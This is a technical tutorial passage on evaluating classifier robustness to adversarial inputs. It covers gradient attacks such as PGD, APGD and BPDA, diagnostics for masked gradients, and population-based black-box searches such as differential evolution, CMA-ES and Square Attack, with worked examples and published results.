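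Larger steps let the search move farther but make it harder to settle on a maximum. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, and ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. At ε = 8/255, that is a step of 2/255.

For images at this budget, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box searches to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention a case that needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether success increases. Pintor and colleagues instead track the best loss so far. If the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement, the search hasn't finished.

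Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well. An input counts as a success if any run finds an adversarial input. Ten runs of 100 steps take at least 2,000 queries.

### Automatic step sizes

With a fixed step size, the loss in PGD often stops rising after a few iterations. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when progress slows.

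The search also adds momentum to dampen zigzags. It computes an ordinary projected step, moves by 75% of that step plus 25% of the previous move, and projects again. Suppose the ordinary step would raise a pixel by 0.04. The pixel rises by the full 0.04 if the previous move also raised it by 0.04, but by only 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 if the previous move lowered it by 0.04.

APGD decides whether to halve the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which at the first checkpoint means 16 or fewer of the 22 moves. It also halves the step size if the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change there. After each halving, the search returns to the best candidate so far. The search therefore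 explores widely at the beginning and refines one candidate towards the end, and the tester only has to choose the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein tested APGD on 43 models against six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). It beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the score difference and 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. With cross-entropy, the mean robust accuracy was 54.00% for APGD and 54.84% for PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. APGD did worse mostly on models with misleading gradients, where constant steps of 2ε worked best.

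### Methods that look for the smallest change

The L2 method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, score of the correct class − highest score of any wrong class)

The second term is zero once the model fails. As with the penalties in the previous section, a weight c that is too small gives a change that doesn't fool the model. But because this term isn't squared, a finite weight is enough. In the same one-feature example, where the model first fails at δ = 1, the second term is c·max(0, 1 − δ), and the minimum is at δ = c/2 for c below 2 and at δ = 1 for any larger c. Carlini and Wagner repeat the minimisation for different values of c to find the smallest one that works, which makes the method slow.

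FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack by Croce and Hein, approximates the model near the current candidate with a linear one and moves to the closest point where the linear model's prediction changes. For a linear model, such as the three-feature approval score in the first section, one projection finds the exact threshold, which is about 0.091. For a network, FAB repeats the projection and keeps pulling the candidate back towards x.

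FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, adjusts the budget ε during the search. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts from δ = 0 with no limit on ε, then alternates between reducing ε as long as the candidate is adversarial and taking a gradient step on δ within the current ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller changes and faster convergence than existing methods for the max norm, the sum of absolute changes and the number of changed features, and comparable results for the L2 norm.

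These methods still follow gradients, so a saturated or misleading gradient stops them as it stops PGD.

### Why a gradient search fails

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences with claims of white-box robustness, all accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were useless to a search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built searches for each of these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly, without exceeding the original budgets.

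The general term for this problem is gradient masking, where the model's gradients vanish or mislead the search even though adversarial inputs exist. A search can also fail to find these inputs when the gradients are correct, either because its steps don't take it far enough or because it gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

| Failure | Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated loss | Rounding turns tiny derivatives into zeros | Zero gradient on confident predictions | Use raw scores and a score difference |
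| Non-differentiable part | The model rounds, compresses or uses decision trees | Error message or zero gradient | Substitute a smooth function in the backward pass |
| Randomness | The model draws new random numbers on each pass | Same input, different loss | Average the gradient over many draws |
| Jagged loss surface | Tiny changes in the input reverse the gradient | Loss jumps between neighbouring points | Average the gradient over nearby points |
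| Short reach | Steps are too few or too small | Loss still rising at the last step | Take more or larger steps |
| Poor local optimum | The basin contains no adversarial input | Restarts end at very different losses | More restarts, another loss or another optimiser |

Saturation can occur even in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. PGD and APGD failed against the three convolutional networks, for some inputs even with no limit on changes to the image, because the computed gradients were numerically zero. The original DLR loss needs a third-highest score, which a two-class model doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted it, and the searches then worked.

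Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to handle non-differentiable parts. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the model squares it. A pixel of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3 and gives an output of 0.09, but the derivative is zero because a tiny change in the pixel doesn't alter the rounded value. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as leaving the pixel unchanged in the backward pass, which gives a derivative of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. One of the nine defences replaced each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. Its accuracy at ε = 0.031 was 50% under its designers' own search and 0% under BPDA.

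Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step. Suppose a feature's derivative is +3 on half of the draws and −1 on the other half. The average is +1, but a search that uses one draw per step moves the feature the wrong way half the time. Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had called a search over many such patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to cut this defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on ten out of ten draws. Using ten draws per step takes ten times as many queries as using one.

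Training can also create misleading gradients by accident. Carlini and colleagues explain that a network trained only on inputs from the fast gradient sign method can learn a loss surface whose gradient near each image points in a useless direction. The single-step search then fails, so the network looks robust although it has hardly improved.

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 inputs each, diagnosed the faults and ran repaired searches:

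| Defence | Main faults of the original search | Robust accuracy, original | Robust accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated loss | 95% | 1% |
| Network that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Jagged loss, wrong candidate returned | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Randomness, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Networks trained to disagree | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
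| Detector that checks how stable a decision is | Raw gradient instead of its sign | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | Search ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Detector with a "reject" class | Raw gradient, search stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

They chose most of these defences because earlier work had already found errors in their evaluations, so we can't infer from the table how common such errors are. Croce and Hein tested a broader sample of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, using a fixed set of searches. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%.

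### Four tests to run

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of bad gradients, and Carlini and colleagues expanded them into a checklist a year later. Four tests cover most of that checklist.

**Enlarging the feasible set** should not lower the success rate, because every input in the smaller set is also in the larger one. A success rate that stays flat well below 100% as the set grows is also suspicious. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran PGD with ten steps of 0.01 at budgets up to 0.30 on networks that detect phishing links and network intrusions. If it starts from the original input, this search can't move any feature by more than 0.10, so it would follow the same path at every larger budget.

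A simple safeguard is to start the search at each larger budget from both the best candidate found at the smaller budget and random points.

**Comparison with random and output-only search.** Given comparable effort, neither random search nor output-only search should beat a working gradient search, which has more information. The comparison should also cover individual inputs, because averages can hide a group of inputs on which only the gradient search fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 random points from F. If any of these is an adversarial input that PGD missed, PGD needs work. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, flags a result when Square Attack, an output-only search, leaves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient methods.

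Passing this test is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound, because output-only searches can fail as well. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a defence with a robust accuracy of 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.63% under a standard set of searches adapted to random models. Accuracy was lower under the standard set, as expected, but max-norm changes computed on a different network reduced it even further. A search with access to the model itself should do at least as well as changes computed on another model, so the gradients may still be unsound.

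With **a very large budget**, a working search should make a classifier fail on nearly every input. At ε = 0.5 in the max norm, any image with values from 0 to 1 can be turned uniformly grey. The model gives this grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy under attack can be at most 10%. Constraints on the data can weaken this test, because fixed features or equations may leave no input of another class in F at any budget.

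Pintor and colleagues ran searches with no limit on perturbation size against six supposedly robust models from the research literature, using ten inputs per model. APGD failed on two to ten of the inputs, depending on the model and the loss. The researchers conclude that the published robustness figures for all six models are unreliable. The failures are a fair reason to doubt the optimiser, but they don't show that adversarial inputs exist within the much smaller budget of 8/255 used for those figures.

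**Adding steps** should not make the result worse, and many steps should beat one. If a longer run continues the same path and returns its best candidate, its result can't be worse, so a worse result usually means the code returned the last candidate instead of the best one. APGD is a partial exception because its checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations, so a longer run takes a different path.

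Rajhans and Khawarev's PGD failed this test. Averaged over all budgets from 0 to 0.30, accuracy on the phishing data was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. On the intrusion data, it was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under the single-step method. Rajhans and Khawarev varied the step size and traced the anomaly to it, which is consistent with the reach check.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against treating the five signs of masked gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test. Some defences that add random noise to a network mask its gradients without showing the usual signs. A tester therefore also needs to look at how the model works and adapt the search to any part that could interfere with the gradient.

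### Recent cases

Masked gradients can still make a defence look robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the compression, but its robust accuracy collapsed under output-only search and BPDA. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same searches, so their robustness was not just a result of masked gradients.

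*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same mistake in the neighbouring field of reconstructing private training images from a model. Researchers had built defences that change the gradients, then tested them against searches with fixed methods and settings. Simple adaptations of the searches recovered substantially more private information against most of these defences.

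Decision trees show the problem most clearly because their output is constant between thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarev tested XGBoost, a popular tree model, with ZOO, a method that estimates derivatives from small changes in the input. On the phishing data, the model's average accuracy was 0.98 under ZOO, practically the same as with no search, and 0.36 under Square Attack, even though ZOO had 980 queries per input at each budget and Square Attack had 150. Raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 changed nothing because almost every derivative it estimated was close to zero.

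*A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (Shankar, Dogga and Cohen, 2026) is harder to interpret. It covers three ordinary image networks and three hybrids that classify with fuzzy rules (rules that can apply to a degree), each tested on four data sets at three budgets. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than PGD did in 33 of the 72 combinations, including all 18 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and all 12 at the smallest budget, 2/255, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

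Shankar and colleagues set α to ε/35 but give no number of steps. At that step size, crossing the box takes 70 steps. If PGD ran for ten, a common default, it could move each pixel by at most 0.29ε from its starting point. This would explain why PGD did worse than Square Attack on the CIFAR images at 2/255 but better at 8/255 and 16/255. At the two larger budgets, that distance may be enough to fool an ordinary network. Square Attack may also have used more computation, since it had 1,000 queries and ten PGD steps use about 20.

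A short reach can't explain the MNIST results, because Square Attack also found very little there. At ε = 0.3, the simplest ordinary network was 97.67% accurate under PGD and 97.38% under Square Attack. Mądry and colleagues reported about 89% at the same budget for a network they had trained specifically to resist such changes. Both searches probably failed, since an ordinary network is unlikely to be so much more robust than that one, and comparing the two searches can't reveal a failure they share. Running them again at ε = 0.5 would settle whether they failed, because no classifier can do much better than guessing at that budget.

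## Running a population-based search and spotting its failures

A population-based search needs only a model's outputs, so it avoids most of the gradient faults described above. It can still miss adversarial inputs if it runs out of queries, starts from poor candidates or settles on one of them too early. The model then looks more robust than it is, as it does after a failed gradient search.

### One generation of differential evolution

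Suppose a change δ has two entries, each limited to the range from −0.6 to 0.6. The best change so far is (0.2, −0.5), and the population also contains (0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). DE takes the difference between two members, scales it and adds it to a third:

(0.2, −0.5) + 0.8 × ((0.6, 0.1) − (0.1, 0.3)) = (0.6, −0.66)

Papers on DE call the scale factor F, which has nothing to do with the feasible set F. It is 0.8 here.

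Crossover then mixes this trial point with a fourth member, which the result may replace. Each entry comes from the trial point with a set probability and otherwise from the fourth member. Suppose the fourth member is (−0.3, 0.4). If both entries come from the trial point, the result is (0.6, −0.66), which clipping changes to (0.6, −0.6). If only the second entry does, the result after clipping is (−0.3, −0.6).

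In differential evolution, selection compares each new candidate with the corresponding old member and keeps the one with the higher loss. If the new candidate's loss is 0.9 and the old member's is 0.7, the new candidate replaces it. This happens for every member, so a generation of 50 takes 50 queries, and the best loss in the population never falls.

Starting from the best member speeds up the search but makes the population's members more alike. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, use the standard version, which starts from a random member. They also pool parents and children and keep the better half, instead of comparing them in pairs.

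DE needs no step-size schedule, because the differences between members shrink as the population converges. But the population also limits where DE can search. Without crossover and clipping, every descendant of 50 members stays in the same 49-dimensional slice of the space, and even a small colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Crossover lets the search leave that slice.

### What the other methods change

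In a genetic algorithm such as GenAttack, described in the first section, the tester has to choose the size of the random noise or set a schedule for it, because the algorithm doesn't derive that size from the spread of the population.

Particle swarm optimisation gives each candidate a velocity and a memory of its best position so far. Suppose a candidate at 0.1 has a velocity of 0.2, its own best position is 0.3, and the swarm's best is 0.9. It keeps half its velocity and adds a pull towards each of the two best positions, with random weights that are both 0.5 in this case. The new velocity is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the candidate moves to 0.7. It moves there even if the loss falls, since its best position is still stored in memory.

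CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws each generation's population from a normal distribution. It then moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best candidates and stretches the distribution along directions in which good candidates lay. If raising two pixels together increases the loss but raising either alone does not, the covariance matrix can adapt so that later candidates are more likely to raise both. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so rescaling the loss does not change the search if the ranking stays the same.

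Natural evolution strategies also sample from a distribution and move it towards better values. Ilyas and colleagues used a method from this family to estimate gradients, keeping the distribution's shape fixed and moving only its centre.

### Why natural evolution strategies are not fully global

Averaged over unlimited samples, that gradient estimate g satisfies

g = E[∇L(x + δ + σu)] = ∇E[L(x + δ + σu)]

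where u is normal noise and E is the average over it. As Roith and colleagues explain, the estimate is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed objective, in which each point's loss is the average loss around it.

In the one-feature example from the first section, smoothing with σ = 0.5 moves the edge of the better basin from 0.3 to about −0.02, so the basin covers 51% of the allowed range instead of 35%. But a search that starts at −0.5 still climbs to −1, where the model works correctly, because the method is still a local search, though on an easier landscape. A large σ can also average away a narrow adversarial region.

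### Consensus-based optimisation

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO), which dates from 2017, moves every candidate towards a weighted average of the population and adds noise. For a maximisation, the average is

c = Σ δᵢ·exp(αLᵢ) / Σ exp(αLᵢ)

where δᵢ is a candidate, Lᵢ is its loss, and α sets how strongly the better candidates dominate. Put three candidates at −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in the one-feature example, where their losses are 0.8, 0 and 1.2. With α = 0, c is the plain average, 0.07. With α = 5 it is 0.70, and with α = 20 it is practically 0.9, the best candidate.

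Each candidate then moves part of the way to c and gets noise proportional to its distance from c. With α = 5 and a move of half the distance, the candidate at −0.8 goes to −0.05 and gets a lot of noise, while the one at 0.9 goes to 0.8 and gets little. This lets poor candidates explore while good ones are refined. Once all candidates reach c, the noise is zero and the search ends.

If every candidate instead jumps all the way to c and receives noise of a fixed size, the method becomes consensus hopping. Roith and colleagues proved that consensus hopping, like a natural evolution strategy, approximates a gradient method. They tested these two methods and CBO on small colour images, targeting a chosen wrong label with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Every search succeeded. The natural evolution strategy needed 1,823 queries on average and consensus hopping needed 1,833, which fits the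 theory. CBO needed 494 on average.

The convergence results rest on assumptions that a real search doesn't meet. Much of the theory on CBO's global convergence applies in the limit of infinitely many candidates, and c approaches the best point only as α grows without bound. The proofs for consensus hopping and natural evolution strategies also assume unlimited samples, a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, and steps that shrink over time. Even then, they guarantee only a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor local optimum. Roith and colleagues leave the case of finitely many samples open, and their experiments used 50 candidates. A ReLU network also violates the smoothness assumption. Finding no adversarial input with CBO is therefore no stronger evidence of robustness than finding none with DE.

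### Encoding and the cost of dimension

The first setting to choose is the encoding, the list of numbers that describes a candidate. Encoding every value of a 224 by 224 colour image takes 150,528 numbers. A full covariance matrix for CMA-ES then has about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries, or 181 GB at eight bytes each. A diagonal matrix needs only 1.2 MB because it stores one entry per number, but it can't capture which pixels should change together.

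Besides the memory problem, gradient estimates from a fixed number of directions become less accurate as the dimension grows. Suppose the loss is roughly linear near the current candidate, and a search measures its slope along 50 random directions. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is then about √(50/(50 + d)). This is 0.13 for the small image with 3,072 values and 0.02 for the large one, where the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient.

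Tiling reduces the dimension of the search by applying the same change to every pixel in a square tile. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proposed it in 2018 because derivatives for neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colours has 7,500 variables, which shrinks the covariance matrix to 450 MB. The search can also refine the grid as it goes. In *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Ughi, Abrol and Tanner start with a grid of 2 by 2 tiles, or 12 variables, and split every tile into four at each stage.

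Tiling makes even random noise an effective attack. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) randomly raised or lowered each tile by the full budget and found that a single draw often fooled ordinary image networks. Independent noise on each pixel is far weaker, as the digit experiment in the first section showed.

A drawback of tiling is that the search can return only tiled changes. On a network trained to resist adversarial inputs, CMA-ES succeeded on 30.4% of 32 by 32 images with a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, and on 40.2% with either 20 by 20 tiles or every pixel treated separately. A tester should therefore try at least two grid sizes before attributing a low success rate to the optimiser or to the model's robustness.

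Changing the encoding can make a larger difference than changing the optimiser. Roith and colleagues ran CBO against Inception-v3, a 2015 image network, with a max-norm budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. CBO failed on 1.5% of images when it searched over tiles and on 20.9% when it searched over the sizes and positions of 50 squares.

The way the encoding enforces the budget also affects the number of queries. If the search clips only the copy it sends to the model, different candidates outside the budget can give the same clipped input and therefore the same loss, which creates flat regions in the loss. In the small-image experiment, diagonal CMA-ES needed 984 queries on average with this method, compared with 840 with the tanh substitution described earlier.

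### Population size, generations, starting spread and stopping

The number of queries is the population size times the number of generations, so 10,000 queries allow 400 generations of 25 candidates or 25 generations of 400. A common rule of thumb for DE is ten candidates per variable. For 7,500 tile variables that means 75,000 candidates, and the search would run out of queries partway through the first generation. Image searches therefore have to use far smaller populations, while a search over 20 free features in a table can follow the rule with 200 candidates.

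As with PGD steps, the search needs more generations if the best loss is still rising near the end.

The starting population should spread over the feasible set. If every DE candidate starts within 0.001 of the original input and the budget is 0.05, the first differences between candidates are at most 0.002 per entry, and the search needs many generations to move outwards. With a max-norm budget, starting at the corners of the box often works well, because effective changes tend to lie there.

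A careless choice of starting values can accidentally put the population at the corners of the allowed region. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, drew starting values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and clipped the changes to ±0.05. Clipping would set 96% of these values to one of the two limits, so their first candidates were close to random tiled noise at full strength.

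If only the success rate matters, a search can stop at its first valid success. Otherwise it should run to the query limit rather than stop when progress first stalls, because the best loss in a population often stays flat for several generations and then suddenly improves. If the candidates have become nearly identical, restarting is a better use of the remaining queries.

### Search with a single candidate

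The (1+1) evolution strategy keeps one candidate, adds random noise to make one child, and keeps the better of the two. In Meunier and colleagues' version, the noise scale doubles after a success and shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4) after a failure. One success and four failures leave the scale unchanged, so it settles where about a fifth of the children succeed. The noise can come from a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large steps. A Cauchy draw exceeds ten times its scale about 6% of the time, while a normal draw practically never does.

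Square Attack, from 2020, is a random search of the same kind with noise designed for images. It starts from random vertical stripes at the limits of the budget. Each step picks a random square, sets the perturbation in each colour channel there to +ε or −ε, and keeps the result if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

These methods are the baseline for population-based search. They have nothing to recombine and almost nothing to tune, so a population is worth maintaining only if it does better with the same number of queries. Square Attack is especially hard to beat on images. In Roith and colleagues' comparison on Inception-v3, it failed on only 0.3% of images and used 197 queries on average. When they used random squares as the noise in CBO, CBO's failure rate fell from 20.9% to 1.2% and its average query count fell to 227, both still slightly worse than Square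 Attack's.

Square Attack and CBO also performed similarly on a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs. With a million queries for each search, robust accuracy was 88.25% under Square Attack and 88.53% under CBO. It was 89.62% under PGD, so PGD had missed some adversarial inputs.

### What the comparisons found

Most comparisons of population methods appeared between 2019 and 2024. Their rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons clearly show what makes a search fail.

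Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 images that it classified correctly, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. All the methods below used 50 by 50 tiles and the tanh substitution.

| Optimiser | Success rate | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, full matrix | 99.2% | 259 |
| CMA-ES, diagonal | 98.7% | 191 |
| (1+1), Cauchy noise | 97.3% | 63 |
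| (1+1), normal noise | 92.8% | 66 |
| DE | 76.0% | 149 |
| Random search | 38.2% | 5 |
| Powell's method | 7.3% | 4,076 |

Powell's method did worse than random search because its initial stage takes a number of queries proportional to the dimension, and 7,500 variables use up most of the query limit. The encoding probably contributed to DE's poor result. With the tanh substitution, a change reaches the edge of the budget only when its variable goes to infinity, and Meunier and colleagues suspect that DE converges too slowly in that case. DE with ordinary clipping might have done better, so the table is weak evidence against DE in general.

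The gaps between the better methods widened when the search had to produce a particular wrong label. On 1,000 images, with a budget of 100,000 queries per image, full CMA-ES succeeded on all of them, the diagonal version on 94.0% and the Cauchy (1+1) strategy on 83.2%. Learning which tiles should change together seems to help more on this harder task, although full CMA-ES takes much longer to run.

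Ughi and colleagues compared five methods that use only a network's outputs to search for inputs that get a particular wrong label. They ran 900 searches per budget on small colour images, with up to 3,000 queries each, and 160 or 200 on large ones, with up to 15,000. GenAttack had the lowest success rate in every setting but one. Square Attack did best on ordinary networks but poorly on large images when the network had been through adversarial training. In that case, at a budget of 0.1, it succeeded on 7% of images, compared with 33% for a method that switches blocks of pixels between the two limits.

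The comparison doesn't show how much of GenAttack's low score comes from using a population. GenAttack grouped random pixels while the two leading methods used blocks, and every method except a new one used the settings its designers recommended.

Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tested whether DE needs gradient estimates. They compared pure DE with a method by Lin and others that uses DE to create an initial population and then follows an estimated gradient. On 50 images and five networks, pure DE always found adversarial inputs within the query allowance, while the combined method performed poorly on every network. But pure DE searched over lists of individual pixels, while the other method changed the whole image. The result therefore favours the combination of pure DE and its pixel encoding, and can't show that the gradient estimate itself did harm.

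In a follow-up, *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) extended the test to 150 images and five versions of DE. The single-objective version was the fastest. A version that also minimised the number of changed pixels consistently produced smaller changes, and undoing unnecessary changes after the search reduced them further.

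The most recent results here, from Roith and colleagues in 2026, also depend on the task. On large images with tiles, where any wrong label counted as a success, CBO needed 417 queries on average against Inception-v3, compared with 630 for full CMA-ES, but failed slightly more often (1.5% against 0.8%). When the search had to produce a particular label, CBO needed 14,478 queries and failed on 3.5% of images, while CMA-ES needed 6,662 and never failed. The CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues, who used different images, so small differences mean little. All the networks compared date from 2014 or 2015, and the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

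### Signs of a failed search

If nearly all successes come in the first generation, the optimiser has contributed little beyond random sampling. Qiu and colleagues ran CMA-ES with a population of 25 against ResNet-50. At ε = 0.05 it took a median of 21 queries, so at least half of the images needed only the first generation. At ε = 0.09 the median was a single query, and all three methods they compared succeeded on more than 95% of images, so those results are of very little use for judging the methods. At ε = 0.01, by contrast, the success rates were 22% for the (1+1) strategy, 36% for a natural evolution strategy and 84% for CMA-ES.

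Testers should therefore report the success rate after the first and last generations, and run random search with the same number of queries. If the rate goes from 60% to 63%, evolution has added three percentage points. A smaller budget or a specified wrong label makes the test more informative.

To measure loss of diversity, the tester divides each variable's current standard deviation across the population by the initial standard deviation. If this ratio has fallen to 0.01 after 20 of 100 generations and the best candidate still doesn't fool the model, the remaining 80 generations will probably achieve little, because DE's steps are now about a hundredth of their original size. Building new candidates from random members instead of the best one, using a larger scale factor or adding mutation can keep the population spread out for longer. These changes are unnecessary if the population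 has gathered around a candidate that fools the model.

Repeating the whole search with different random seeds shows how much the results depend on the seed. If each of five runs succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs, but together they succeed on 80, then a single run misses a quarter of the inputs known to be vulnerable, and there may be other vulnerable inputs that no run found. If all five runs succeed on the same 60 inputs, more seeds are unlikely to help, but a fault shared by all the runs could still be causing them to miss vulnerable inputs.

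A plateau in the loss can come from the model or from the search. Suppose the best score difference levels off at −0.4 with 50 candidates and at +0.1 with 200. The positive difference means the larger population has found an adversarial input, so the first plateau was a limit of the search. Both runs need the same number of generations for this check. With the same number of queries, the larger population would get only a quarter as many generations and might look worse because it hadn't finished.

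If the search plateaus at the same level even with a larger population, the encoding may be the cause, as the 10 by 10 grid was in the experiment on small images. The model's output can also be too coarse to guide the search. If the model returns only a label, all unsuccessful candidates tie unless the tester supplies another score.

A tester who has access to gradients can also check the population-based search by running it from scratch, under the same constraints, on inputs for which PGD has already found adversarial changes. If the search misses half of these, its failures on the remaining inputs are weak evidence that the model is robust.

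## Choosing between them: dimension, gradients and local optima

Researchers who choose a population-based search often justify it with an argument in which no step follows from the one before: the model is nonlinear, so it has many local optima, so a gradient search will get stuck in a poor one, so the problem needs a global optimiser.

A nonlinear model can have a single optimum. For example, the three-feature approval model from the first section becomes nonlinear if we pass its score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any score into a probability. A higher score still means a higher probability, so the worst change is the same as before and one gradient step finds it.

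Most neural networks do have many local optima, but their number says little about whether a gradient search will fail. Suppose the loss around some input, with a single feature and ε = 1, is

L(x + δ) = 0.5δ + 0.2·sin(40δ)

This function is a gentle slope with ripples, and it has 14 local maxima between −1 and 1. A gradient search with small steps climbs the ripple it starts on and stops at the top. If the model fails whenever L exceeds 0, nine of the maxima are high enough, and a search from a random start has a 68% chance of reaching one of them. If the model fails only when L exceeds 0.65, only the ripple at δ = 0.98 is high enough, and the chance is 5%. The landscape is the same in both cases, so the share of starting points that lead to an adversarial input is what matters.

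### Restarts against a population

If a random start leads to an adversarial input with probability p, then R independent restarts find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

If each restart succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 95.4%. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p restarts, which is 3,000 when p is 0.001. For uniformly random starts, Tjeng and colleagues equate p with the share of the feasible set that lies in the basin of some adversarial input. Sixty restarts of 100 steps take 12,000 queries, slightly more than the 10,000 that many population-based searches use per image.

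The formula applies to one input at a time, and p can differ greatly between inputs. Suppose p is 0.1 for half of the vulnerable inputs and practically zero for the rest. The average is 0.05, but 60 restarts find adversarial inputs for only half of the vulnerable inputs. A tester should therefore plot the success rate against the number of restarts. If the curve flattens, a different loss or optimiser is a better use of queries than more restarts.

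A population can do better than restarts when its candidates carry useful information about each other. In the rippled example, if two candidates are one unit apart, the right-hand one always has the higher loss, because the slope adds 0.5 and the ripples can take away at most 0.4. Independent restarts can't use this trend, but selection moves the population along it to the right, and a short gradient search from the right-hand end then reaches the best maximum.

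Recombination can help too. Suppose the features form ten groups, each group adds to the loss separately, and a random start puts each group in its good basin with probability 1/2. A restart gets all ten groups right with probability 1/1,024, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,070 restarts. A population of 20 random starts almost certainly contains a good version of every group, and crossover can combine them if it swaps whole groups. The advantage disappears if the groups interact strongly or if crossover splits them up. In an image network, where neighbouring pixels act together, crossover that picks each pixel separately may well split the groups.

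If the only adversarial inputs lie on a narrow, isolated peak, a population-based search has no trend to follow and no good partial solutions to combine. It then depends on a starting point that happens to be near the peak, as restarts do.

### What a gradient costs

The backward pass that gives a gradient search all its derivatives at once uses reverse-mode differentiation. Take a tiny network with u = 2x₁ − 3x₂, h = max(0, u) and L = h². At x = (2, 1), the forward pass gives u = 1, h = 1 and L = 1. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the end:

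1. The derivative of L with respect to h is 2h = 2.
2. The ReLU is on, so the derivative with respect to u is also 2.
3. The derivatives with respect to the inputs are 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 2 × (−3) = −6 for x₂.

Each step of the backward pass corresponds to a step of the forward pass and takes a similar amount of arithmetic. A general result limits the computation needed for the loss and its gradient together to about five times that needed for the loss alone, for any number of inputs. The main drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values of the forward pass.

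Without a backward pass, a tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one input value at a time and measuring how the loss changes. For an image with 3,072 values, this takes 3,073 forward passes, one for the original and one for each change. A hundred gradient steps then take 307,300 forward passes, compared with 100 forward and 100 backward passes when a backward pass is available.

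The number of outputs doesn't matter either. A model that predicts the temperature at 10,000 points has 10,000 outputs, but its mean squared error is a single number, so one backward pass gives the whole gradient. Computing each output's derivatives separately would take 10,000 backward passes, but a gradient search doesn't need those derivatives.

The advantage is small when there are few inputs. For a model with five inputs, finite differences can estimate the gradient in six forward passes, so a lack of derivatives is a weak reason to avoid gradient search.

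### How search without gradients scales with dimension

As the previous section showed, a gradient estimate from a fixed number of measured slopes gets less accurate as the dimension d grows. If the loss is linear over an L2 ball, the best step based on slopes measured along m random perpendicular directions achieves about √(m/d) of the full gradient's gain. With d = 3,072, reaching half of that gain takes about 768 measurements, and reaching a tenth takes about 31.

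Search without gradients is therefore quick when a small part of the possible gain is enough to fool the model. This is probably one reason a single-candidate evolution strategy fooled an ordinary image network in a median of 63 queries, despite searching over 7,500 tile variables. The dimension matters much more against a robust model, where the search needs most of the possible gain.

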